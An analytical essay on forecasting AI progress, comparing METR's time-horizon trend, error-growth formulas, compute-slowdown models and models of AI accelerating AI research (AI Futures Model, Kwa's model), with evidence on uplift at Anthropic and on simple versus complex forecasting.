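Other choices matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the slope. METR also corrected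 a mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons by more than earlier ones. The correction lowered them by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 110 days, or about 3.6 months. The update added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new figure is about half the original seven months, but slightly longer than the 89 days that METR had found for models since 2024. Because the tasks changed again, these numbers don't show that growth has slowed since January. They also don't show the steady shortening that the AI 2027 curve requires, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the sixth takes 2.7.

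Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: METR's 50% horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI, which merges many benchmarks into one number), an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test. This is a better test than closeness of fit, because a flexible curve can closely match the points it was fitted to and still predict later ones poorly.

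Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines (on a logarithmic scale for METR's measure) fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on the results.

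Epoch AI's result makes a single seven-month trend since 2019 look doubtful, but it doesn't show which curve should replace it. Several of the curves that bend upward did about as well as the pair of lines, and one of the eight candidates reaches infinity on a finite date. If a new training method moved AI onto a faster straight line, the doubling time should now stay roughly constant until the method stops producing gains, but if AI progress is speeding up further progress, the doubling time should keep falling. METR had already warned in its original paper that training AI to carry out long tasks might be a one-time boost. A six-month test cannot distinguish these possibilities because the curves diverge mainly after a year or two.

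Data from unreleased models may help to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He argues that Anthropic's newer internal models, which METR was able to examine, rule out that explanation. Outside forecasters normally don't have that data.

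### How error grows with distance

Even a forecaster who has the right kind of curve will make larger errors further ahead. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how much larger in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using the costs of 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, where one year's shock is independent of the next, the variance of the forecast error is

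K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the forecast horizon in years, and m is the number of years of past changes used to estimate the average growth rate. The first term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel because some are up and some are down, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of time. The second comes from error in the estimated average growth rate. That error repeats every year in the same direction, so its effect grows in proportion to time. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the past record.

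The same formula can describe time horizons if doublings replace changes in cost. For example, a forecast could start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which had a 50% horizon of an hour on METR's revised tasks, and extend the seven-month doubling trend. That trend rests on about six years of data (m = 6). The shock size is a guess because the record is short. On the revised tasks, the 50% horizon hardly changed between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, then doubled four times in the 15 months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A typical shock of one doubling a year (K = 1) seems reasonable, perhaps a little low.

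For one year ahead, the trend gives a horizon of 3.3 hours. The variance is 1 + 1/6, so the standard deviation is 1.08 doublings. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of 2.6. The range is therefore 1.3 to 8.6 hours. For five years ahead, the trend gives 380 hours, a little over two work months. The variance is 5 + 25/6, so the standard deviation is 3.03 doublings. The 80% range extends a factor of almost 15 each way, from 26 hours to 2.8 work years.

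In terms of dates, the one-year forecast is uncertain by about 10 months in either direction, and the five-year forecast by about 27 months. These ranges assume a constant underlying growth rate. Farmer and Lafond's fuller version widens them by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year, as happened with many of the technologies they studied.

We can already check the one-year forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. This is above the forecast's 80% range, though METR's error bars for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). One miss is not surprising for an 80% range, but it is what we would expect if the underlying rate had changed in 2024.

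A forecaster could respond by using only the recent, faster data, but two years of data give a much poorer estimate of the average growth rate than six. Under the formula, the 80% range for a five-year forecast widens from a factor of 15 each way to a factor of about 41. Using the longer record keeps the range narrower but may include a growth rate that no longer applies, and forecasters will face this tradeoff until more years have passed.

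### If computing power grows more slowly

None of these calculations includes a reason for the trend to end. The most obvious one is that companies have been adding computing power at an exponential rate and may not be able to keep up that pace for much longer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how a slowdown would affect time horizons.

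Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective compute. Making training more efficient takes experiments, which also need computing power, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After an adjustment period that the authors put at some months, efficiency grows in proportion to the computing power used for experiments. If ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective training compute, and r is the growth in efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute, then

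growth of horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

If companies divide their computing power between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both kinds grow at the same rate, g, and the equation becomes

growth of horizon = ε × (1 + r) × g

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and computing power grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model requires ε to have been constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves that of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. The paper's estimates for OpenAI are about 0.45 for ε and 0.95 for r, which means each doubling of computing power brings about 0.9 doublings of the horizon.

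Whitfill and colleagues checked whether ε is constant by comparing smaller and larger models from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the training methods are nearly the same and only the computing power differs. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizon within families, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently the companies had divided computing power between model size and training data. The line flattened a little for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

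The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its computing power will keep growing at about the old rate until roughly 2028 and then grow more slowly. Under this forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because more doublings remain after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from seven to 14 months in 2028, a milestone two doublings away at that point arrives 14 months late, while one ten doublings away arrives almost six years late. Slower growth therefore causes the longest delays for the high thresholds that forecasters use to represent automating a whole job.

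Two of the paper's checks suggest how much the result depends on its assumptions. If the model includes human researchers, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. Allowing for the flattening among the largest models has a much larger effect, raising the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% from two years to seven.

A more serious limitation is the model's stated assumption that AI will not do research well enough to speed up progress without more computing power. Evidence from 2026 casts doubt on it. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and found that the company's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using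 AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Readers cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The faster doubling time also changes which milestones a slowdown would delay. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon reaches one work month in autumn 2027, and the 80% horizon, starting from Mythos's four hours, reaches it around the end of that year. Both dates fall before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections, so the seven-year delay would not occur for this milestone. A slowdown would still delay Lifland's ten-year threshold, which the 80% horizon would reach at the end of 2029 at the same pace, but in late 2031 if the growth rate halved at the start of 2028.

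## How do the models handle AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies use their own systems to write code and run experiments, which may partly explain why METR's doubling time has shortened. If AI makes research faster, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up research further. A forecast for the next few months can mostly ignore this feedback loop, because AI's contribution won't change much in that time. Over two or three years, the loop can change the forecast date substantially, so the models need equations for it.

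### AI 2027's rule

In the AI 2027 timelines model, research speed depended on how far AI had come towards the Superhuman Coder. AI Futures Project describes the rule in terms of logarithms: an AI halfway to the milestone in effective compute provides half of the milestone's speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If p is the fraction of the distance covered, v₀ the research speed now and v₁ the speed at the milestone, then

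speed = v₀ × (v₁ ÷ v₀)^p

Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast now and will make it five times as fast at the milestone, which would be five years away without any help from AI. Halfway through the research needed to reach the milestone, the speed is 2.3 times the unaided rate. Reaching the milestone takes two years and four months instead of five years, with 19 months spent on the first half of the research and nine on the second.

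Suppose the speed at the milestone is only 2x. The first year then brings 14 months' worth of progress instead of 16, a difference too small to measure reliably, but the milestone arrives 13 months later than it would at the higher speed. A forecaster who misjudges how much AI speeds up AI research can therefore look right for a year and still miss the date badly.

The rule did not properly account for diminishing returns. Under the rule, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In practice, researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. The rule also treated labour as the only input to software progress, although researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

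When the group corrected both problems in the AI Futures Model, the date for the Superhuman Coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, with every input at its middle value. AI's weaker effect on research, which includes the correction of an error in the old code, accounts for about two of the five years. Adding computing power for experiments accounts for another year. The remaining two come from slower projected growth in companies' computing power and staff, and from new values for other inputs, mainly for the time-horizon trend.

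### The AI Futures Model's three stages

The AI Futures Model divides research into coding and research taste. More coding labour lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste makes each experiment more useful. Both raise software efficiency and therefore effective compute. Effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its research taste is, so AI progress feeds back into further research.

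In the first stage, AI takes over coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. The speed-up is modest because the company still has to wait for experiments to run and only people can do some of the coding tasks. The model combines human and AI labour with a formula in which a surplus of one kind of coding work only weakly makes up for a shortage of another. Labour and computing power are also slight complements, so increasing one while the other stays fixed brings diminishing gains.

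The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches the best human researcher's. Its length depends partly on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automated. With Kokotajlo's inputs from December 2025, the model projects that AI will have the taste of a median researcher at a leading company by May 2030, when it makes coders ten times as fast. He thought this sounded about right, but said he trusted the model less on what happens after coding is fully automated than on when that happens.

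In the third stage, AI does all the research. Extra code helps less and less by then because computing power limits the number of experiments, so acceleration depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. AI Futures Project summarises this balance as b, the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is 0.7, each doubling takes 70% as long as the last. If b is above 1, improvements in taste alone can't sustain the acceleration.

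The AI 2027 model had a b of about 0.7. The AI Futures Model's middle value is 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes b times as long as the one before, five doublings (a 32-fold speed-up) take 17 months at 0.7 and 45 months at 1.2. But b varies widely across simulations, falling below 1 in 38% of them and below 0.7 in 17%. The company's computing power also keeps growing in the model, so research can speed up even when b is above 1.

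There is very little data for estimating b, since no AI has yet done all of a company's research. The group used how quickly AI moved through the human range on other tasks to estimate how fast its taste will improve. In 2026 the group also accounted for the time needed to train a new system before the company benefits from a better method, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely in the model.

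### Kwa's two equations

Kwa left out research taste and time horizons, and treated all research work as one set of tasks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* gives the result, which fits in two equations. The first says how fast software efficiency grows:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

The second says what fraction of research tasks AI can do:

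f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| S′ | Rate at which S increases | Follows from the first equation |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| f | Fraction of tasks that AI can do | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
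| α | How much extra labour helps | About 0.10 to 0.35 |
| ζ | How much extra computing power helps | About 0.5 to 0.9 |
| β | How quickly further software gains get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from the starting values |
| v | How quickly effective compute turns into automation | 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2 |
| σ | The S-shaped logistic function, which keeps f between 0 and 1 | Fixed |

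The ranges for α and ζ follow from Kwa's figures for their sum and for labour's share of that sum. He calls most of his values educated guesses.

The term L ÷ (1 − f) represents the bottleneck from tasks that AI can't do. Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, it does it so fast that nobody has to wait, so people concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI can do half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people as before, and if AI can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. No amount of AI work on the 99% makes up for the last 1%, and f never quite reaches 100%. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, AI eventually takes over all the coding.

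A hundred times as much labour doesn't make research a hundred times as fast. With an α of 0.225, the middle of its range, the increase is

100^0.225 = 2.8

Research speeds up by less than the increase in labour because extra workers get in each other's way, duplicate each other's ideas and share the same computers. Automating 99% of the work makes research between 1.6 and 5 times as fast, depending on α, the exponent on labour. Making research ten times as fast through labour alone would take about 28,000 times as much labour, which means automating 99.996% of the tasks. The exponent on computing power, ζ, is much higher. If ζ is 0.675, so that the two exponents add up to 0.9, then 19 months of growth in computing power at the current rate contributes as much as automating 99% of the work.

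Diminishing returns reduce the gain further. Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which is research output divided by S^β. If β is 0.5, a company whose software has become 100 times as efficient needs ten times as much research output to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. A one-off research speed-up of 2.8x therefore raises the growth rate only temporarily. If the other inputs keep growing as before, software efficiency ends up 2.8², or about eight, times as high as without the speed-up. At fivefold growth a year, that is a lead of about 15 months.

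Better software raises f, which speeds up research again. But when f is close to 100%, the labour term grows roughly in proportion to (C × S)^v, so software can speed up its own growth without faster growth in computing power or staff only if α × v exceeds β. This never happens in Kwa's ranges, where the highest α × v is 0.23 and the lowest β is 0.3. Kwa meant the model to be cautious in this way. Even so, in most of his simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035, because computing power and automation both keep growing.

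The date of 99% automation is easy to approximate by hand. With a middle value for v, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold for automation to rise from 37.5% to 99%. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches the required level in autumn 2031. Kwa's simulations, which include the feedback loop, diminishing returns and slower growth in staff and computing power after 2029, give a median of 2032. The forecast therefore depends mostly on growth that would happen without the loop. When he varied one input at a time, β and v moved the date most, while labour's share of research had little effect because labour and computing power both grow fast.

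### Growth in the wider economy

Kwa and the AI Futures Project both set the future growth of computing power as an input to their models. In GATE, Epoch AI's model, that growth depends partly on AI's effect on the economy. AI takes over tasks in ordinary industries, total output rises, and investors put part of the extra output into chips and data centres, which make better AI possible.

GATE also has a research loop like the one in Davidson's takeoff model. As AI Futures Project explains, both models split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimate the increase in effective compute needed to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. The automated share and the available computing power then determine how fast software improves. Neither Davidson nor the GATE team claims that their model is a good guide to what happens after AI can do all the research.

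The economic loop is slower than the research loop because companies have to build factories and power supplies. In near-term forecasts, it mainly affects what happens after full automation. Lifland's model gave a 43% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60% in his all-things-considered forecast, largely because the model left out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

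### How much AI speeds up engineers

All three versions need a figure for how much AI helps now. METR ran the most rigorous test in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Most used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that they had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and even afterwards believed it had sped them up by 20%.

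Because of the random assignment, harder tasks are unlikely to explain the result, but the study covered sixteen people working on code they knew very well, with AI systems that are long out of date. The result still matters because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that these did speed developers up meaningfully, but that the method no longer worked well. Some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to help too much to go without it. Many also ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured how much work they did. METR therefore thought its measured speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x was too low.

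Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. According to The Indian Express, users of the company's most capable internal model reported about 12x by October, up from 4x in the spring survey and double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a precise way to define how much AI speeds up a company's work. AI provides a true 4x speed-up if the company would be equally happy to give it up and have its technical employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought a 4x speed-up at Anthropic was very unlikely. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he estimated that the speed-up for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic was 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x shortly before Mythos was announced.

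METR (2026) also criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It considered the October figures, from informal Slack polls, very weak evidence. Two of the reasons, according to Infobae (2026), are that people put little effort into their answers and that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

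Records of code are harder to distort through wishful thinking, but they may be no easier to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Kwa (2026) estimated how much eight times as much code would raise a researcher's total output. If coding used to take half of the researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. The estimate changes little under different assumptions about how easily extra code can replace other work. If extra code couldn't replace any other work, researchers could at most double their code before the rest of their work held them up. So an eightfold increase is evidence against a bottleneck that severe, as long as the new code is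 about as useful as the old.

That condition may fail because AI often writes more lines for the same job, and people ask it for extras they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long, a rough figure from METR's 2025 trial, the speed-up falls to about 2x. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

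Research as a whole speeds up by less than the researchers do, since it also needs computing power. With the labour exponent of 0.55 that Greenblatt suggests, research goes 1.7 times as fast when researchers work 2.5 times as fast. This exponent is higher than the 0.225 above because it applies to people working faster, not to having more people. In the AI Futures Model, having a hundred times as many coders helps roughly as much as having coders who work ten times as fast.

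### How much AI speeds up a whole company

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, looked at the company's overall progress. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

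The estimate rests partly on the company's internal index, which shows a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis was done, and that including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI probably improves faster on these than on the rest of research.

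Modelers need to know how much of the acceleration comes from AI, because acceleration from other causes does not feed back on itself in the same way. METR's guess was about 80%, with substantial uncertainty, and it thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI's analysis of reasoning models gives an example of another cause, a new training method, which can make scores rise faster without AI having done the research. Outsiders can judge the 2x estimate much better than its cause because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to say exactly how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster.

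Anthropic's statements about how much AI speeds up research changed quickly. In April it described AI's contribution as well short of doubling the pace of progress. In August it wrote in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

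### What the evidence implies for the inputs

In Kwa's model, even extensive automation can have only a small effect on the pace of research. If AI can do half of all research tasks, labour doubles, but with an α of 0.225 research speeds up by only 17%. A company could easily miss a speedup that small in a few months of test scores, even if AI were writing most of its code.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is therefore hard to fit into the model. With Kwa's starting values, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so twice that pace on a logarithmic scale is 169-fold growth a year. If computing power still grows 2.6-fold, software efficiency has to grow 65-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is 2.6 times as many doublings. With an α of 0.225, that requires about 70 times as much labour as in January 2026. AI would already have to be able to do about 99% of research tasks. In the model's median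 forecast, AI reaches that level in 2032.

Attributing only 80% of the speed-up to AI lowers the required increase in labour from 70-fold to 39-fold. Without that adjustment, setting α at the top of its range lowers the increase to 15-fold, which still implies that AI can do at least 95% of the tasks. Yet Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted people and made few fully autonomous contributions. Either the index overstates Anthropic's progress, AI caused less of that progress than METR thinks, or the model underestimates the effect of AI labour. The third explanation is quite possible, because the model leaves out research taste and any help AI gives with tasks it can't do alone.

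Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, largely accepts METR's finding and works backwards in a similar way. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. She estimates that software progress would have to be two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, because the required speed-up is the square of the gain in software progress. She raises this to perhaps 10x because ideas would get harder to find during the months of faster progress.

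Cotra's figure roughly agrees with the calculation from Kwa's model, since 70 times as many workers are worth about as much as workers who are eight times as fast. It is also close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report, but it doesn't confirm their answers, because it depends on METR's 2x and on Cotra's assumption about computing power.

METR's figure for Anthropic is higher than Kwa's starting values allow, so a forecaster who accepts it has to raise the model's current research speed-up, which brings the forecast dates forward. How far they move depends on whether the forecaster raises f or α. A higher f means AI has already done most of the automating, so the 99% milestone is close, whereas a higher α means the remaining automation will speed up research more than Kwa expected, which mainly affects what happens after that milestone.

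Better records could help separate f from α. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time, how computing power is allocated, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of staff. If researchers stop spending time on a kind of task but the company still gets it done, that is fairly direct evidence about f. Estimating α would also require knowing how much this sped up research.

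## Does a more detailed model forecast better than a simple one?

Nobody can yet rank the models by accuracy, because none of the milestones they forecast has arrived. The indirect evidence favours a simple model for predicting the date of the next milestone and a detailed one for questions about what happens afterwards. The AI Futures Model had 33 parameters when Kwa counted them for METR in February 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project also published a forecast with three. Kwa's own model has eight, and two of those, f and α, can't be estimated separately from existing records.

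| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model | Uplift model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 | 3 |
| Milestone | Automated Coder, then later stages up to superintelligence | 99% automation of AI research | Automated Coder |
| Central date | Late 2030 | 2032 | May 2028 |
| Inputs | Lifland, December 2025 | Kwa, February 2026 | Kokotajlo, August 2026 |

These dates don't show that simpler models give earlier or later forecasts, because the milestones and the forecasters differ.

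### The case for detail

A forecaster who expects companies to build data centres more slowly can enter the slower growth into the AI Futures Model and see how much the forecast date changes. With a trend line for coding uplift, they can only guess how much to lengthen the doubling time. The AI Futures Project extended the model in 2026 partly to estimate the effect of policies that limit computing power.

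Modeling inputs separately also helps distinguish the causes of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic probably gave its more productive researchers extra computing power for experiments, and that this explains part of the company's recent acceleration. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual pace, a formula from Greenblatt implies 1.24 times as much progress, even with no change in how much AI helps. A model with a single trend would count all of that extra progress as AI's contribution.

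If a model has separate stages, new evidence about one stage can change the forecast for that stage alone. In 2026, preliminary results from the evaluation group P-Zero Research suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than Lifland had assumed, so he raised two of his inputs. The three-parameter model has no such inputs, which considerably affect the forecast for what follows the Automated Coder. In April, Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that the forecast time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years when he replaced Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast taste improves with his own.

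A detailed model also makes more predictions that can turn out wrong. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's study of Anthropic implies AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the AI Futures Model had put the chance of this below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group. The three-parameter model could not be tested against this result, because it forecasts only coding uplift.

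But when a model with 33 parameters fails, it is hard to tell which part is wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations but reached no firm conclusion. The model may not be at fault. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

### The case against it

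Kwa accepts that complex models can be more accurate, but warns that they are harder to understand, more sensitive to their assumptions and prone to overfitting. Overfitting, in which a model with many adjustable numbers matches the noise in past data, is less of a danger here because the authors set most of the numbers by judgement. But a forecaster who has to choose 33 numbers can unintentionally arrive at almost any date.

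Some of the choices are easy to miss. The model's curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do levels off at 105%, a number Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary. Any ceiling above 100% guarantees that AI eventually does all the coding. The code also contained an approximation that readers of the published forecasts could hardly have noticed. It treated the current pace of research as if people were working without AI, which made the forecast dates too early as AI began to help. The AI Futures Project corrected it in August 2026.

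The model's forecast is most sensitive to the input that controls whether time horizons grow superexponentially. Kwa found that changing this input alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and he doubts that time horizon is defined well enough to determine the right value.

Kwa's own model leaves out time horizons and still gives 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. This is good evidence that forecasts of the early 2030s don't need superexponential horizons. It is weaker evidence for the date, because the model depends on an assumed value for how quickly effective compute turns into automation. At the fast end of Kwa's range for that value, the hand calculation in the previous section gives 99% automation around the start of 2029. At the slow end, his sensitivity analysis gives 2036 or later. That spread is narrower than 21 years, but the range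 is an educated guess. The two models also share some assumptions, since Kwa drew on other timelines models for his values and based his path for computing power after 2030 on the one in the AI Futures Model.

Most of the 33 parameters hardly affect the disagreement over when the Automated Coder will arrive. In April 2026, the model gave a date of June 2028 with Kokotajlo's middle inputs and November 2029 with Lifland's. Lifland changed Kokotajlo's inputs to his own one at a time. Lengthening the current doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved the date to October 2028. Then raising the required 80% horizon from one year to 125 years moved it to December 2029, so all the other differences together changed the date by only a month. The exercise supports using explicit models, because it shows the two men what they disagree about. It also suggests that a much smaller model would have given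 them nearly the same dates.

### Evidence from other fields

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) covers 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasts in 32 papers by researchers in business and economics. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers, and in the 25 that gave figures, complexity raised the forecast error by 27% on average.

Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand how it works and how the forecasts bear on their decisions, regardless of how many parameters it has. Armstrong once interviewed analysts at a large company that had paid a high price for a model of how advertising affected its market share. None of them could explain how the model worked, even though the seller had given courses on the method. The AI Futures Model probably isn't simple by this standard either,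 since Kwa found it very complex even after writing a summary of it.

They do recommend splitting a problem into parts, which the AI Futures Model does. In one study they cite, forecasting traffic accidents separately for urban roads and other roads was more accurate than making a single forecast in at least 76% of comparisons. But splitting works best when there is reliable information about each part, and it may not help when data is scarce. Coding and research taste may well have different causes, which is a reason to model them separately, but there is very little data on taste.

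The Makridakis competitions, in which teams use different methods to forecast the same data, give more mixed results. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that simple methods were about as accurate as sophisticated ones in the first three. In the fourth, which used 100,000 data series, sophisticated methods were significantly more accurate, though INSEAD Knowledge reports that pure machine learning did worse than standard statistical methods. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of other methods (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018). In *Is there a golden rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2015) warn that no single way of extending a trend suits every problem.

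Complex methods probably need a lot of data to correct their errors. Teams in the fifth competition had more than five years of daily Walmart sales records, in 42,840 series, and had to forecast the next 28 days. They could first practise on an earlier 28-day period, submitting up to five attempts a day and seeing their scores. AI forecasters have only a few dozen measurements and must forecast milestones that are years away and have never happened before. Kwa thinks it is probably impossible even to test his model against past progress, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

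The comparison with sales forecasting also understates the case for detailed models, because simple methods do well when the future resembles the past, as sales usually do over 28 days. Researchers build detailed AI models because they expect AI to change the pace of its own development, which extending a past trend would miss. The evidence from other fields is therefore a good reason to distrust parameters that no data constrain, but not to leave out this feedback loop.

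### The three-parameter forecast

The AI Futures Project's simplest model assumes that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution. If D is the doubling time, U₀ the uplift now and U₁ the uplift at the Automated Coder, then

months to the Automated Coder = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that uplift was 2x, that it would be 20x at the milestone, and that uplift minus one would double every 5 months. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028. Uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November, so people could check the forecast well before 2028 if they could measure uplift reliably.

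The table shows how the date changes with the other two figures Kokotajlo considered for current uplift, METR's 1.04x and the 4x from Anthropic's spring survey.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 months (March 2029) | 44 months (April 2030) |
| 2x | 15 months (November 2027) | 21 months (May 2028) |
| 4x | 9 months (May 2027) | 13 months (September 2027) |

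The choice of threshold matters less. In the full AI Futures Model, uplift at the Automated Coder is 32x in the median case, and using 32x as the threshold instead of 20x adds only three and a half months.

Evidence since August has widened the range of estimates for current uplift. Tadepalli contrasts the 12x from Anthropic's staff polls with about 1.3x, a figure derived from asking OpenAI's researchers how much computing power or staff they would give up to keep the newest AI. With a 5-month doubling time, the Automated Coder is four months away at 12x and 30 months away at 1.3x. The 1.3x probably understates AI's total contribution, because OpenAI asked its researchers to compare the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older AI, rather than with no AI.

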